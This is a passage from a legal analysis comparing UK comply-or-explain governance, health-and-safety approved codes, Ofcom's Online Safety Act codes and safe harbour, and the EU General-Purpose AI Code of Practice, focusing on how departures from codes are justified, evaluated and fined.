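The FRC defends the system on the grounds that companies differ. In remarks published with its 2025 review, its director of regulatory standards said that clear explanations are "just as valid as compliance" and often tell investors more (FRC, 2025). The pump company's case shows the appeal of this argument, since a strict nine-year limit would have forced out its chair halfway through a takeover, even though the reason for the limit may not apply to her.

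Flexibility may also allow a stricter code. Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, argued in 2015 that comply or explain had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. For example, a law limiting chairs' terms would have to suit almost every company, so Parliament might settle for twelve years, whereas the Code can recommend nine and let companies that exceed the limit explain why. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) also reports Bischoff's figure that 94 per cent of companies had complied with all the provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014.

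However, high compliance is not clearly a success. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) criticised companies for striving to declare strict compliance and for preferring "tick-box compliance" to good reporting. If companies comply to avoid attention, some will adopt arrangements that do not suit them instead of using the Code's flexibility. HSF Kramer also notes concerns that some companies have claimed full compliance when they had departed from a provision.

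Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested making some provisions compulsory. By 2004, at least a third of the directors were non-executive at 98 per cent of companies, and the few companies that fell short were among the least likely to explain why. Requiring this by law would have done little harm. A law would have done more harm where companies often had specific reasons not to comply, such as with the provision on appointing a senior independent director. The suggestion seems sensible, though it assumes that a company with a good reason would have written it down.

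### Explaining and proving

Comply or explain requires a company that departs from a code only to give its reasons, whereas a defence under section 17 of the British safety Act requires it to prove that it achieved the required result. If comply or explain applied to the company that sent a cleaner into a chemical tank with a gas detector and a radio, the company could report that it had not posted a second person at the entrance because its tanks were small and its staff experienced. If that was its honest reason, it would have satisfied the rule even if the radio did not work inside the tank, but a court applying section 17 would consider whether the radio worked.

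One clear advantage of comply or explain is that the company has to disclose the departure every year, before anything goes wrong. Section 17 requires no disclosure, so HSE might not find out about the missing second person until the cleaner was in hospital.

Explaining a departure from the code also suits governance better than it would suit safety. Nobody could prove in court that a chair is still independent in her tenth year, so requiring proof would in practice ban chairs from serving that long. Shareholders bear most of the loss if the board chooses badly, so they have some reason to care, and it is fairer to leave the decision to them. Workers such as the tank cleaner bear the safety risk but have no vote on the company's reasons.

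### Who would read an AI developer's explanation

Suppose a code for AI developers calls for testing a model on a set of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and software tools available to the model. A developer uses its own tasks instead, allows one attempt at each, and publishes an explanation. If the developer writes only that its tests suit its model better, the explanation is as uninformative as Rentokil's. A specific explanation would describe the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and give the model's scores on both sets of tests.

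Even then, most readers could not check it. A shareholder in the pump company can look up when the chair joined the board and watch how the business performs under her. Someone who reads that a model failed 48 hacking tasks out of 50 cannot tell how well the developer elicited the model's abilities. To find out, they would need the tasks, records of the attempts and probably the model itself, perhaps without the safeguards that make it refuse to help with hacking. The developer would have good reasons not to publish all of this, since the tasks might help an attacker and later models might learn the answers.

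The developer's investors are the obvious counterpart to shareholders, and some of them could put real pressure on it. But if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, much of the harm falls on patients, while investors may gain from an early release. Customers can go elsewhere, though many will care more about price and usefulness than about how the developer tested the model's ability to hack. Outside researchers are better placed to find faults in the tests, but they have no vote and can check the results only if the developer gives them access.

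Independent testers with guaranteed access could do the checking, but someone else would have to act on what they found. A regulator could do both if it had enough skilled staff and the power to demand confidential records. In the EU, a provider that has not signed the code can give the AI Office a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. If a regulator can reject an explanation and penalise the developer, the developer would have to convince it that the tests work. That is much closer to what section 17 requires of an employer than to explaining itself to shareholders in an annual report.

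## Ofcom's online safety codes and the protection they give

Online services that depart from a British safety code already have to justify doing so to a regulator. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires them to take proportionate steps to protect users from illegal content, and children from some content that is legal for adults. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes that describe these steps in detail. A service that follows the codes is treated as complying with its duties, a safe harbour that section 17 of the 1974 Act does not give employers.

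The Act applies to search engines and to sites and apps where users can share content with each other. The government estimated that it would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, including 25,000 in the UK, of which 80 per cent would have fewer than ten employees. Smith (2026) cites these figures in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* to warn against designing the rules around a few huge social networks. Providers that breach the Act can be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of global revenue, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A volunteer who runs a small forum would understandably prefer a list of measures to an open-ended duty.

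### How sections 49 and 50 work

Under section 49, a provider "is to be treated as complying" with a duty if it takes all the relevant measures that a code recommends for that duty. Relevance depends on the provider and its service, so a knitting forum need not do everything the code recommends for a large video site.

A provider can also choose its own method, which the Act calls "alternative measures". It must then record what it has done and explain how this meets the duty, according to *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, a chapter of the policy statement Ofcom published with the first codes in December 2024. The provider must pay particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Ofcom must consider whether the method covers all the relevant parts of the service and includes safeguards for those rights when it assesses the method.

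Under section 50, a provider's failure to follow the code does not "of itself" make it liable. Courts and Ofcom must take any relevant provision of the code into account, but they need not treat anything as proved, which makes section 50, as written, more lenient than section 17.

Neither section specifies who has to prove that an alternative is good enough. Taylor Wessing's *Illegal harms safety duties commence under OSA* (2025) advises that the onus is on the service, so following the codes will be the easiest route for the vast majority. That is sound practical advice, because a provider with no written explanation has broken the record-keeping rules however good its method is. But Ofcom can fine a provider only if it is satisfied that the provider has breached a duty, so a provider whose evidence doesn't settle whether it did can argue that it should not be fined.

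The phrase "equally effective" also reappears in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), which uses it to describe what Ofcom expects of services that do not adopt one of the code's measures. Under the UK government's memorandum on a later set of amendments, *Shared EM to for Crisis Response Measures*, providers are likewise expected to demonstrate equivalence. The test in section 49, however, is only whether the provider has complied with the duty. As in workplace safety, a method could be somewhat less effective than the code's and still be proportionate, though few providers would want to be the first to argue this.

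Because a provider that follows a code counts as having complied with the relevant duty, Parliament kept more control over these codes than over HSE's. Ofcom must consult a long list of bodies and send its draft to the Secretary of State, who normally lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. The Secretary of State can order changes on limited grounds, such as national security, but cannot require Ofcom to recommend a particular measure.

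### A file-sharing site and a different detector

Suppose a firm with eight staff runs a site where anyone can upload a file and share the link. Its risk assessment finds a high risk that people will use the site to distribute images of child sexual abuse. The first codes expected high-risk services, including small file hosts, to look for such images by hash matching, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*.

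Hash matching software converts each uploaded image into a short string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of images already known to be illegal. Some kinds of hash will still match if the copy has been resized or slightly altered. The site can block a matching file without any of its staff looking at it. But the software cannot find an image that nobody has yet added to the database.

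The firm would rather use a classifier, a program trained to judge from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. In one month, users upload a million lawful images and 1,000 illegal ones, of which 800 are already in the database. Suppose that hash matching would find 95 per cent of the known images, while the classifier finds 80 per cent of all the illegal ones but wrongly flags one lawful image in a thousand:

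| | Hash matching | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Known illegal images found, out of 800 | 760 | 640 |
| New illegal images found, out of 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Total found | 760 | 800 |
| Lawful images wrongly flagged | Almost none | 1,000 |

These invented figures show why the two methods are hard to compare. The classifier finds more illegal images in total, so the firm could claim to have the better method, but it misses 160 known images, four times as many as hash matching would. More than half of the files it flags are lawful, and some of these may be family photographs that staff have to open. The firm would have to show how it protects its users' privacy, and Ofcom would have to weigh the extra detections against the intrusion.

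Ofcom would probably also ask why the firm had not used both tools. If the firm added hash matching and took the code's other measures, it would return to the safe harbour, which would end the argument. This may be the simplest reason so few providers seem to test the alternative route. Meta wanted Ofcom to offer more than one way into the safe harbour for each measure, which would have helped a firm with a good method of its own.

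### Risks that no measure covers

Suppose the firm uses only hash matching but notes in its risk assessment that users are also sharing newly made images. The first code recommended no automated tool for finding these. If the firm took every measure that applied, including those on handling complaints and removing content, it could leave new images undetected and still be treated as complying.

Charities thought this defeated the purpose of the Act, because section 10 requires providers to manage the risks that their assessments identify. The 5Rights Foundation complained in its *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025) that the 40 measures in the draft children's code did not address every risk in Ofcom's register. In a Commons debate in February 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), an MP similarly argued that gaps in the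 codes matter because providers that follow the codes are safe from penalty.

Some companies also objected to the incentives the codes create. Airbnb told Ofcom that a very prescriptive code could lead services to adopt the recommended measure instead of investing in something more effective. Others feared that services already doing more than the code recommends might cut back. The 1972 noise code had a similar effect on employers, but the judges in *Baker* could ask whether it had fallen behind the science, whereas section 49 makes no exception for an outdated code.

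The Online Safety Act Network, which campaigns for stronger regulation, pointed out that Ofcom had acknowledged the problem during its consultations. The Network proposed an extra measure recommending that every provider address all the risks in its own assessment. Ofcom rejected this in December 2024, saying that Parliament had created the safe harbour and that Ofcom had no power to remove it. The Act also requires measures to be proportionate, and clear and detailed enough for providers to know what they involve. Ofcom argued that it could not assess the cost of a measure covering every risk, and that providers could not tell whether they had done enough to be protected.

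Smith supports the requirement for detail because people should be able to predict what the law demands of them. The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, had complained that the children's code read like a technical document for companies, and Smith replies that it is meant to be one. He adds that clear rules also protect users, because an overcautious platform might otherwise remove their posts.

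Ofcom is right that it could not abolish the safe harbour, but its argument about clarity is less convincing. The same chapter describes some of the code's measures, including those on performance targets and on tracking new illegal harms, as "general" and as leaving providers considerable flexibility. Ofcom could perhaps have written a similar measure for risks the code does not cover, such as one recommending that a provider choose a response to each high risk, set a target for it and report the results to its board. This would have given providers less certainty but left fewer risks unaddressed.

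Ofcom instead strengthened the measures on governance, so that providers have formal processes for reporting and auditing the risks that remain after they follow the code. It also noted that providers may do more than the code requires. The file-sharing firm's managers would therefore know about the new images, but the code would not require them to do anything further. The Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice* accused Ofcom of using its interpretation of the Act as a "justification for inaction".

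By September 2026, however, an Ofcom spokesperson was saying that the regulator's work had ensured that companies "must implement all measures necessary to address the risks identified", according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘refused commissioner’s requests to see tech companies’ risk assessments’*. This is hard to reconcile with section 49 if a company has followed a code that does not cover one of its risks. Outsiders also cannot easily check what companies have done. Ofcom refused to show the Children's Commissioner companies' risk assessments, citing legal limits on what it can disclose about businesses. Under comply-or-explain, shareholders can at least read a listed company's explanation in its annual report.

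### Closing the gaps by revising the codes

Ofcom has responded to the criticism mainly by adding measures over time. This works fairly well with a safe harbour, because a provider that ignores a new measure loses its protection when the measure comes into force.

But each addition to the codes takes a long time. In December 2024 Ofcom announced plans to consult on hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. The consultation opened in June 2025, and the change took effect 21 months after the announcement, on 30 September 2026.

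The gap in the file-sharing example will have lasted about as long. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on detection technology. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament that Ofcom now recommends technology to find previously unidentified abuse images. The recommendation covers all file-sharing services, and Ofcom expects it to take effect from early 2027, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. The first illegal content duties became enforceable in March 2025, so the firm could have left such images undetected for nearly two years without losing its safe harbour.

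Ofcom told a Lords committee, in written evidence quoted by Smith, that the pace was slow partly because of its duties to consult, gather robust evidence and respect human rights law. Those duties are hard to give up when following a code can protect a company from a fine. A mistake in ordinary guidance does less damage, because a regulator can still act against someone who relied on the guidance.

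Ofcom now wants to be more prescriptive. In 2024 it said it was less likely to recommend a specific measure while the relevant technology was changing. The Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom is considering directing certain services to use particular technologies and will consult on this in 2027. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, said the November package would "impose important additional legal duties". The duties are in the Act, and the codes only recommend ways to meet them, but a provider that cannot afford a dispute with Ofcom may treat the recommendations as binding.

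### Fines, blocked sites and untested alternatives

In its first 18 months of enforcement, Ofcom investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers a total of more than £6 million, according to its *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that Ofcom had issued 11 fines by October 2026, and that companies had paid two and were appealing against one.

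No published case appears to have depended on whether an alternative measure was good enough. The best-known fines went to pornography sites without effective age checks. Ofcom fined Xgroovy, for example, £700,000 for this and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*. Like the Legionella prosecutions, these cases reveal little about how a well-documented alternative, such as the firm's classifier, would be judged.

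File-sharing services have mostly avoided that argument. Mondaq reports that several responded to Ofcom's enforcement work by adopting hash matching or blocking visitors from the UK. Ofcom accepts blocking as an alternative to safety measures for protecting British users. For a small foreign site, blocking may be cheaper than following the code or proving that something else works.

There may also be a practical bias towards the code. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it", as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) records. If a provider uses an alternative, Ofcom has to measure that alternative against the duty instead.

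In November 2026 the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026). This does not show that the safe harbour is to blame, because weak measures, or platforms' failure to carry them out, could have produced the same result.

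### The Information Commissioner's codes

The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in the UK, also issues statutory codes. The Data Protection Act 2018 has no counterpart to the safe harbour in section 49 of the Online Safety Act, so an organisation that follows a code can still be found in breach. Section 127 of the 2018 Act has almost the same wording as section 50 of the Online Safety Act. Failing to follow a code does not in itself make anyone liable, but courts and the Commissioner must take its relevant provisions into account. An organisation that departs from a code is not presumed to be in breach, although data protection law separately requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with it.

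A service can qualify for Ofcom's safe harbour and still depart from one of the Commissioner's codes. Ofcom's first code recommended default settings that make it harder for strangers to find or contact children, but only on services with a high risk of grooming. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objected that the Commissioner's Age Appropriate Design Code calls for such defaults on "all services likely to be accessed by children". A games site with a low risk of grooming could omit these defaults and keep Ofcom's protection. The Commissioner could still count the omission against it in a data protection case, because section 49 covers only duties under the Online Safety Act.

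The Commissioner is also due to write a code on AI and automated decisions. Ministers committed to this in 2025 while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. In June 2025 the Commissioner's office included the code in its AI and biometrics strategy but had not yet drafted it. Section 127 would give the finished code the same status as the others. If an employer used AI to reject job applicants without following the code, a tribunal would have to consider the code's relevant provisions but could still decide that the employer had handled the applicants' data lawfully.

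## The legal effect of signing the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has less legal force than Ofcom's codes in Britain. A developer that signs the Code may rely on it to show compliance with the EU AI Act, but signing does not guarantee that the developer will be treated as complying. A developer that does not sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Signing makes less legal difference than commentary on the Code sometimes suggests, and the bigger difference may be in how closely the Commission questions signers and non-signers.

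Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

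### Codes, standards and other adequate means

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026. The amendments did not change Article 55(2), which lets a provider "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives a provider "the presumption of conformity" for the obligations that the standard covers. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 53(4) sets the same rules for the duties that apply to all providers.

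A harmonised standard would give providers a useful presumption of conformity. If the standard called for ten attempts at each hacking task, a provider that made ten attempts would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would need evidence that the evaluation was still inadequate. A provider that relies on a code can offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Act does not specify how much weight that evidence carries.

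No harmonised standard seems to exist yet for general-purpose models. If one is published, it would probably replace the Code only for the obligations it covers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a commentary written while the Code was still in draft, warns that a standard could eventually supersede the whole Code. That is a fair reading of "until a harmonised standard is published" in Article 55(2), but probably too broad. A standard might cover only cybersecurity, and it would be odd if providers then could no longer use the Code for their evaluations. Article 55(2) also later mentions adherence to a code and compliance with a standard side by side.

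### How the Code was made

Work on the Code began in July 2024. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. By the Commission's count, the process involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups, rightsholders and governments. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions, as well as feedback from 40 workshops.

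The drafters missed Article 56's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission received the final text on 10 July, according to the press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers then had just over three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August.

The Code contains twelve commitments in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters have one each and apply to all providers. The other ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk and includes the commitment to evaluate them. A signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market, describing the risks it assessed and what it did about them, whereas an employer that follows an approved code sends HSE no comparable report.

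### Who signed, and why Meta refused

To sign the Code, a senior executive fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. The announcement *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", so it concerns future conduct and proves nothing about any particular test. Signatories may withdraw at any time (European Commission, 2025). The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

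Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code in July 2025, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under the Commission's rule, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter. xAI can therefore rely on the Code for its model evaluations, but it must show another adequate way to meet the duties on documentation and copyright.

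Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission says the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

Kaplan has a point about the content, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside testers, whereas the Code normally calls for testing by independent evaluators as well as the provider's own staff. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar difference for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. They think the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious use of agents, while the Code demands extensive precautions against it.

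The Commission is right, though, that nobody has to sign the Code and that skipping one of its measures is not in itself an offence. Meta's objection is stronger against how the Commission uses the Code with companies that don't sign. If the Commission asks these companies to compare their own measures with the Code's, they have to account for the measures they think go too far.

### Whether an adequate code is an approved one

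On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission published an opinion on the Code. It found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The Code had no key performance indicators, which the Act calls for "as appropriate", but the Commission considered the Code's reporting commitments sufficient for the time being and left open the option of reassessing the Code later. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the AI Board, which represents the member states, was to give a separate assessment.

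The opinion does not settle whether the 2025 Code is "an approved code of practice", and the last sentence of Article 55(2) applies to providers that do not adhere to one. Until July 2026, Article 56(6) distinguished adequacy from approval. The AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under a procedure involving the member states, and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Commission does not appear to have done this for the 2025 Code.

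The strict reading of Article 55(2) was never very convincing. On that reading, the Code was adequate but never approved, so even a company that signed it had to demonstrate alternative adequate means. But the article's first sentence lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. A signatory could also argue that following a code the Commission had found adequate was itself an adequate means.

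The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve codes. The new Article 56(6), as published on EUR-Lex, provides only for the adequacy assessment, which the Commission now makes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Recital 41, in the law's preamble, explains that the Commission does not strictly need to approve these codes by an implementing act because they have "limited legal effect". The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", although it cites Article 54(2), on representatives of foreign providers, where it evidently means Article 55(2).

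The amendment left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), where it refers to a procedure that no longer exists. A court would very probably read the word as "assessed as adequate". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the text, and on any other reading no code could count as approved. The Commission's opinion of August 2025 predates the new wording, but under both versions the test is whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, so there is little reason to think the opinion has lapsed.

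The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had pointed out that the Act never defined the phrase. It could have worked like a rule in German labour law that lets the state extend an industry's collective agreement to employers that never joined it. In that case, the Commission could have made the Code binding on Meta. The phrase also appears in the EU's data protection law, where it may mean only that a code is valid across the whole Union.

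Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, again by an implementing act, if it finds a code inadequate. These rules would apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. But the Commission would first have to conclude that the Code it endorsed in 2025 was no longer adequate, which it might well do if testing methods advanced and the signatories refused to update the Code.

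### The supposed presumption of conformity

Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. For codes of practice, it uses the looser phrase "rely on ... to demonstrate compliance". The different wording in consecutive sentences suggests that the legislators intended different effects. Some commentary therefore overstates the protection signatories have. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, for example, states that once the AI Office has found a code adequate, signatories can use their adherence "as a presumption of conformity with regulatory requirements".

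The Code's first objective, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, includes the warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That wording leaves room for a presumption of conformity, which the Commission could rebut with good enough evidence. Recital 41 is much clearer. It states that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and since July 2026 it has been hard to argue otherwise.

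Following the Code is still useful evidence. If the Commission objected to an evaluation that a signatory had independent evaluators carry out as the Code describes, it would have to explain why a measure from a code it had found adequate was not enough. The provider could also invoke the EU principle of legitimate expectations, which sometimes holds an authority to precise assurances it has given. But the AI Act does not rule out action against a provider that followed the Code, just as the 1974 Act does not protect an employer that followed an approved code.

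The signature alone is worth much less, because the adequacy opinion assesses the text of the Code, not any company's conduct. There will also be disputes about whether a signatory has followed the Code, since it often asks for measures that are "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" without giving figures. The Commission has begun to publish guidance on this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should manage the risks, interprets one of the ten safety commitments by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and produces a detailed checklist. If the Code needs this kind of interpretation, it can hardly work as a simple list of steps that earns protection, even though it is voluntary.

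### What the Commission asks of signatories and others

The Commission has said that, for signatories, it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory whether independent evaluators tested the model, when, and with what access, and compare the answers with the Model Report, without first having to work out what Article 55 requires of an evaluation.

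For the first year, the AI Office also promised to assume good faith if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, and not to "reproach them for violating the AI Act". It made no such promise to other providers. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers began. However, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

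A provider that has not signed must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code. For example, a provider that used no outside testers in an evaluation might identify the Code's measure on independent evaluators and describe what it did instead, such as three weeks of testing by employees who had not helped build the model and had access to a version without safeguards. It would acknowledge that all the testers worked for a company that profits from the model's release. It would then argue that it still satisfies Article 55, perhaps because outside evaluators tested an earlier, very similar model and got the same results as its own staff.

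The AI Office might accept this, or ask for the test records or access to the model. The Commission warns that providers outside the Code may face more requests for information and access throughout a model's life, because it will know less about how they comply. That explanation is reasonable, and the prospect of more requests gives providers a reason to sign. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raised the opposite concern, that companies might stay out because they expected the Commission to spend its limited resources on signatories that broke their promises. The Commission's published policy makes it risky to stay out for that reason.

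A gap analysis, like the phrase "equally effective" in British safety advice, risks holding a provider to the Code instead of the law. Article 55(2) requires the provider's means to be adequate for complying with the Act, and the Code may set a higher standard. The Commission mentions the gap analysis only as an example of how to explain a provider's measures, so a provider could instead argue directly from Article 55. But an official who knows the Code will naturally ask why the provider's evaluation does less, so a provider that omits the comparison will probably have to make it later.

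### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, impose fines and order providers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office's power to test a model directly may be its most useful one in a dispute about evaluations. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the scientific panel that advises it raises an alert about systemic risk. It can appoint experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through an API (the interface software uses to query it) or even to its source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine.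 HSE's inspectors have a similar power to test the water in an office, but evaluating an AI model takes far more skill and computing time than testing a water sample.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office has enough people for this. Gardhouse et al. argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The EU's legislators seem to share the concern, since the preamble to the 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff.

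The Commission has said it will turn to its new formal powers where dialogue with providers is not enough. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. These began in the first year, and the Commission said it would continue them in August and, if anything, hold more. It also said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were carrying it out.

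The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says he thinks the title "Simple request for information" undersold the requests. The AI Office expected providers to have checked whether the Act covered their models, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

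That second expectation is a little stricter than the law, if Mätzler has described it accurately. A provider that has not signed the Code must comply with Articles 53 and 55, but the Act does not require it to comply with the Code's chapters by any means. The AI Office may give this distinction little weight until a provider challenges it.

The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. There seem to have been no fines under these rules so far, and there is no published decision on what would make an alternative evaluation adequate.

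### How the Code affects a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the Act. It can also fine one that ignores a request for information, disobeys an order to take measures or refuses access to a model. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore have to pay up to

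0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million.

The €15 million figure is the limit only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not on this list. The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory for skipping a measure if the signatory still meets its duties under Article 55. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that signatories may face additional financial penalties for violating commitments, which is at best an incomplete account of Article 101. Commitments can affect the amount of a fine, because the article requires the Commission to take into account those "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets the amount.

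The article does not specify whether this should raise or lower the fine. A signatory could argue that it deserved a reduction because it had adopted demanding commitments, kept nearly all of them and reported honestly to the AI Office. The Commission might answer that the company had promised to bring in outside evaluators, had told customers and regulators that it followed the Code, and had then saved time by leaving the evaluators out. A signatory will most likely get credit for commitments it kept and little leniency for one it broke knowingly, but no decision has confirmed this.

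A British judge can count an employer's failure to follow an approved code against it at sentencing, as happened to Faltec, even if the employer never promised to follow the code. Article 101, however, refers to commitments that a provider has made. Meta has made none under the Code, so the Commission apparently could not use the Code's commitments for or against Meta when setting a fine.

### One missing evaluation under both laws

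Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk after only its own staff have tested the model's ability to hack computer networks. The Code called for independent evaluators, and none of its exceptions applied. The developer insists that its internal tests were rigorous. To compare the two laws, suppose also that Britain has a duty worded like Article 55 and that its regulator has approved the Code's measure on independent evaluators as a code of practice.

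In Britain, the regulator would prosecute the developer for failing to evaluate the model properly, and would have to prove that no independent evaluators had tested the model although the code called for them. Article 55 does not limit the duty to what is reasonably practicable, so section 17 would apply in full, as it did with the missing handrail. On HSE's reading, the developer would then have to show that its internal tests had still met the duty.

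The EU procedure initially depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. If it has, the AI Office can ask why the Model Report mentions no outside evaluators and treat the omission as a failure to adhere to the Code. The developer may then argue that its own tests complied with Article 55. A developer that has not signed should already have explained its approach, because Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance even if nobody has accused it of a violation.

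| | Section 17 rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must prove | That the developer departed from the code, and any other element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | For this fine, that the developer intentionally or negligently infringed the Act |
| What the developer must show | That its tests met the duty anyway, on the balance of probabilities (HSE's view) | If it does not follow the Code, that its own means of compliance are adequate; the Act sets no standard of proof |
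| Who decides | Magistrates, or a judge and jury | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | An unlimited fine, and up to two years in prison for an individual at fault | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Appeal | To a higher criminal court | To the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The penalties in the British column are for the main offences under the 1974 Act, and a law on AI might set different ones.

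The duty to demonstrate compliance is separate from the burden of proof in a case about a fine. Article 55(2) requires a developer that does not adhere to the Code to demonstrate its compliance to the Commission, but Article 101 allows a fine only when the Commission finds an infringement. A developer's failure to persuade the Commission does not automatically mean that its evaluation broke the law.

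The Commission might try to close that gap with Article 55(2), which is itself a provision of the Act and uses the word "shall". A developer that submits nothing has plainly breached it. The Commission could also argue that a developer whose explanation is unconvincing has failed to "demonstrate" adequate means, and can be fined for that alone. This reading would be harsher than section 17, because the developer could lose without the Commission proving anything about the quality of its tests.

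The EU courts would probably resist that argument. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In competition cases, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies, the courts require it to prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt. Article 101 of the AI Act also requires intention or negligence, which is hard to reconcile with fining a developer that made a serious attempt to explain itself. The better view is that Article 55(2) obliges the developer to produce a reasoned case with evidence, and that the Commission must then prove a breach of Article 55(1) to fine the developer for a poor evaluation.

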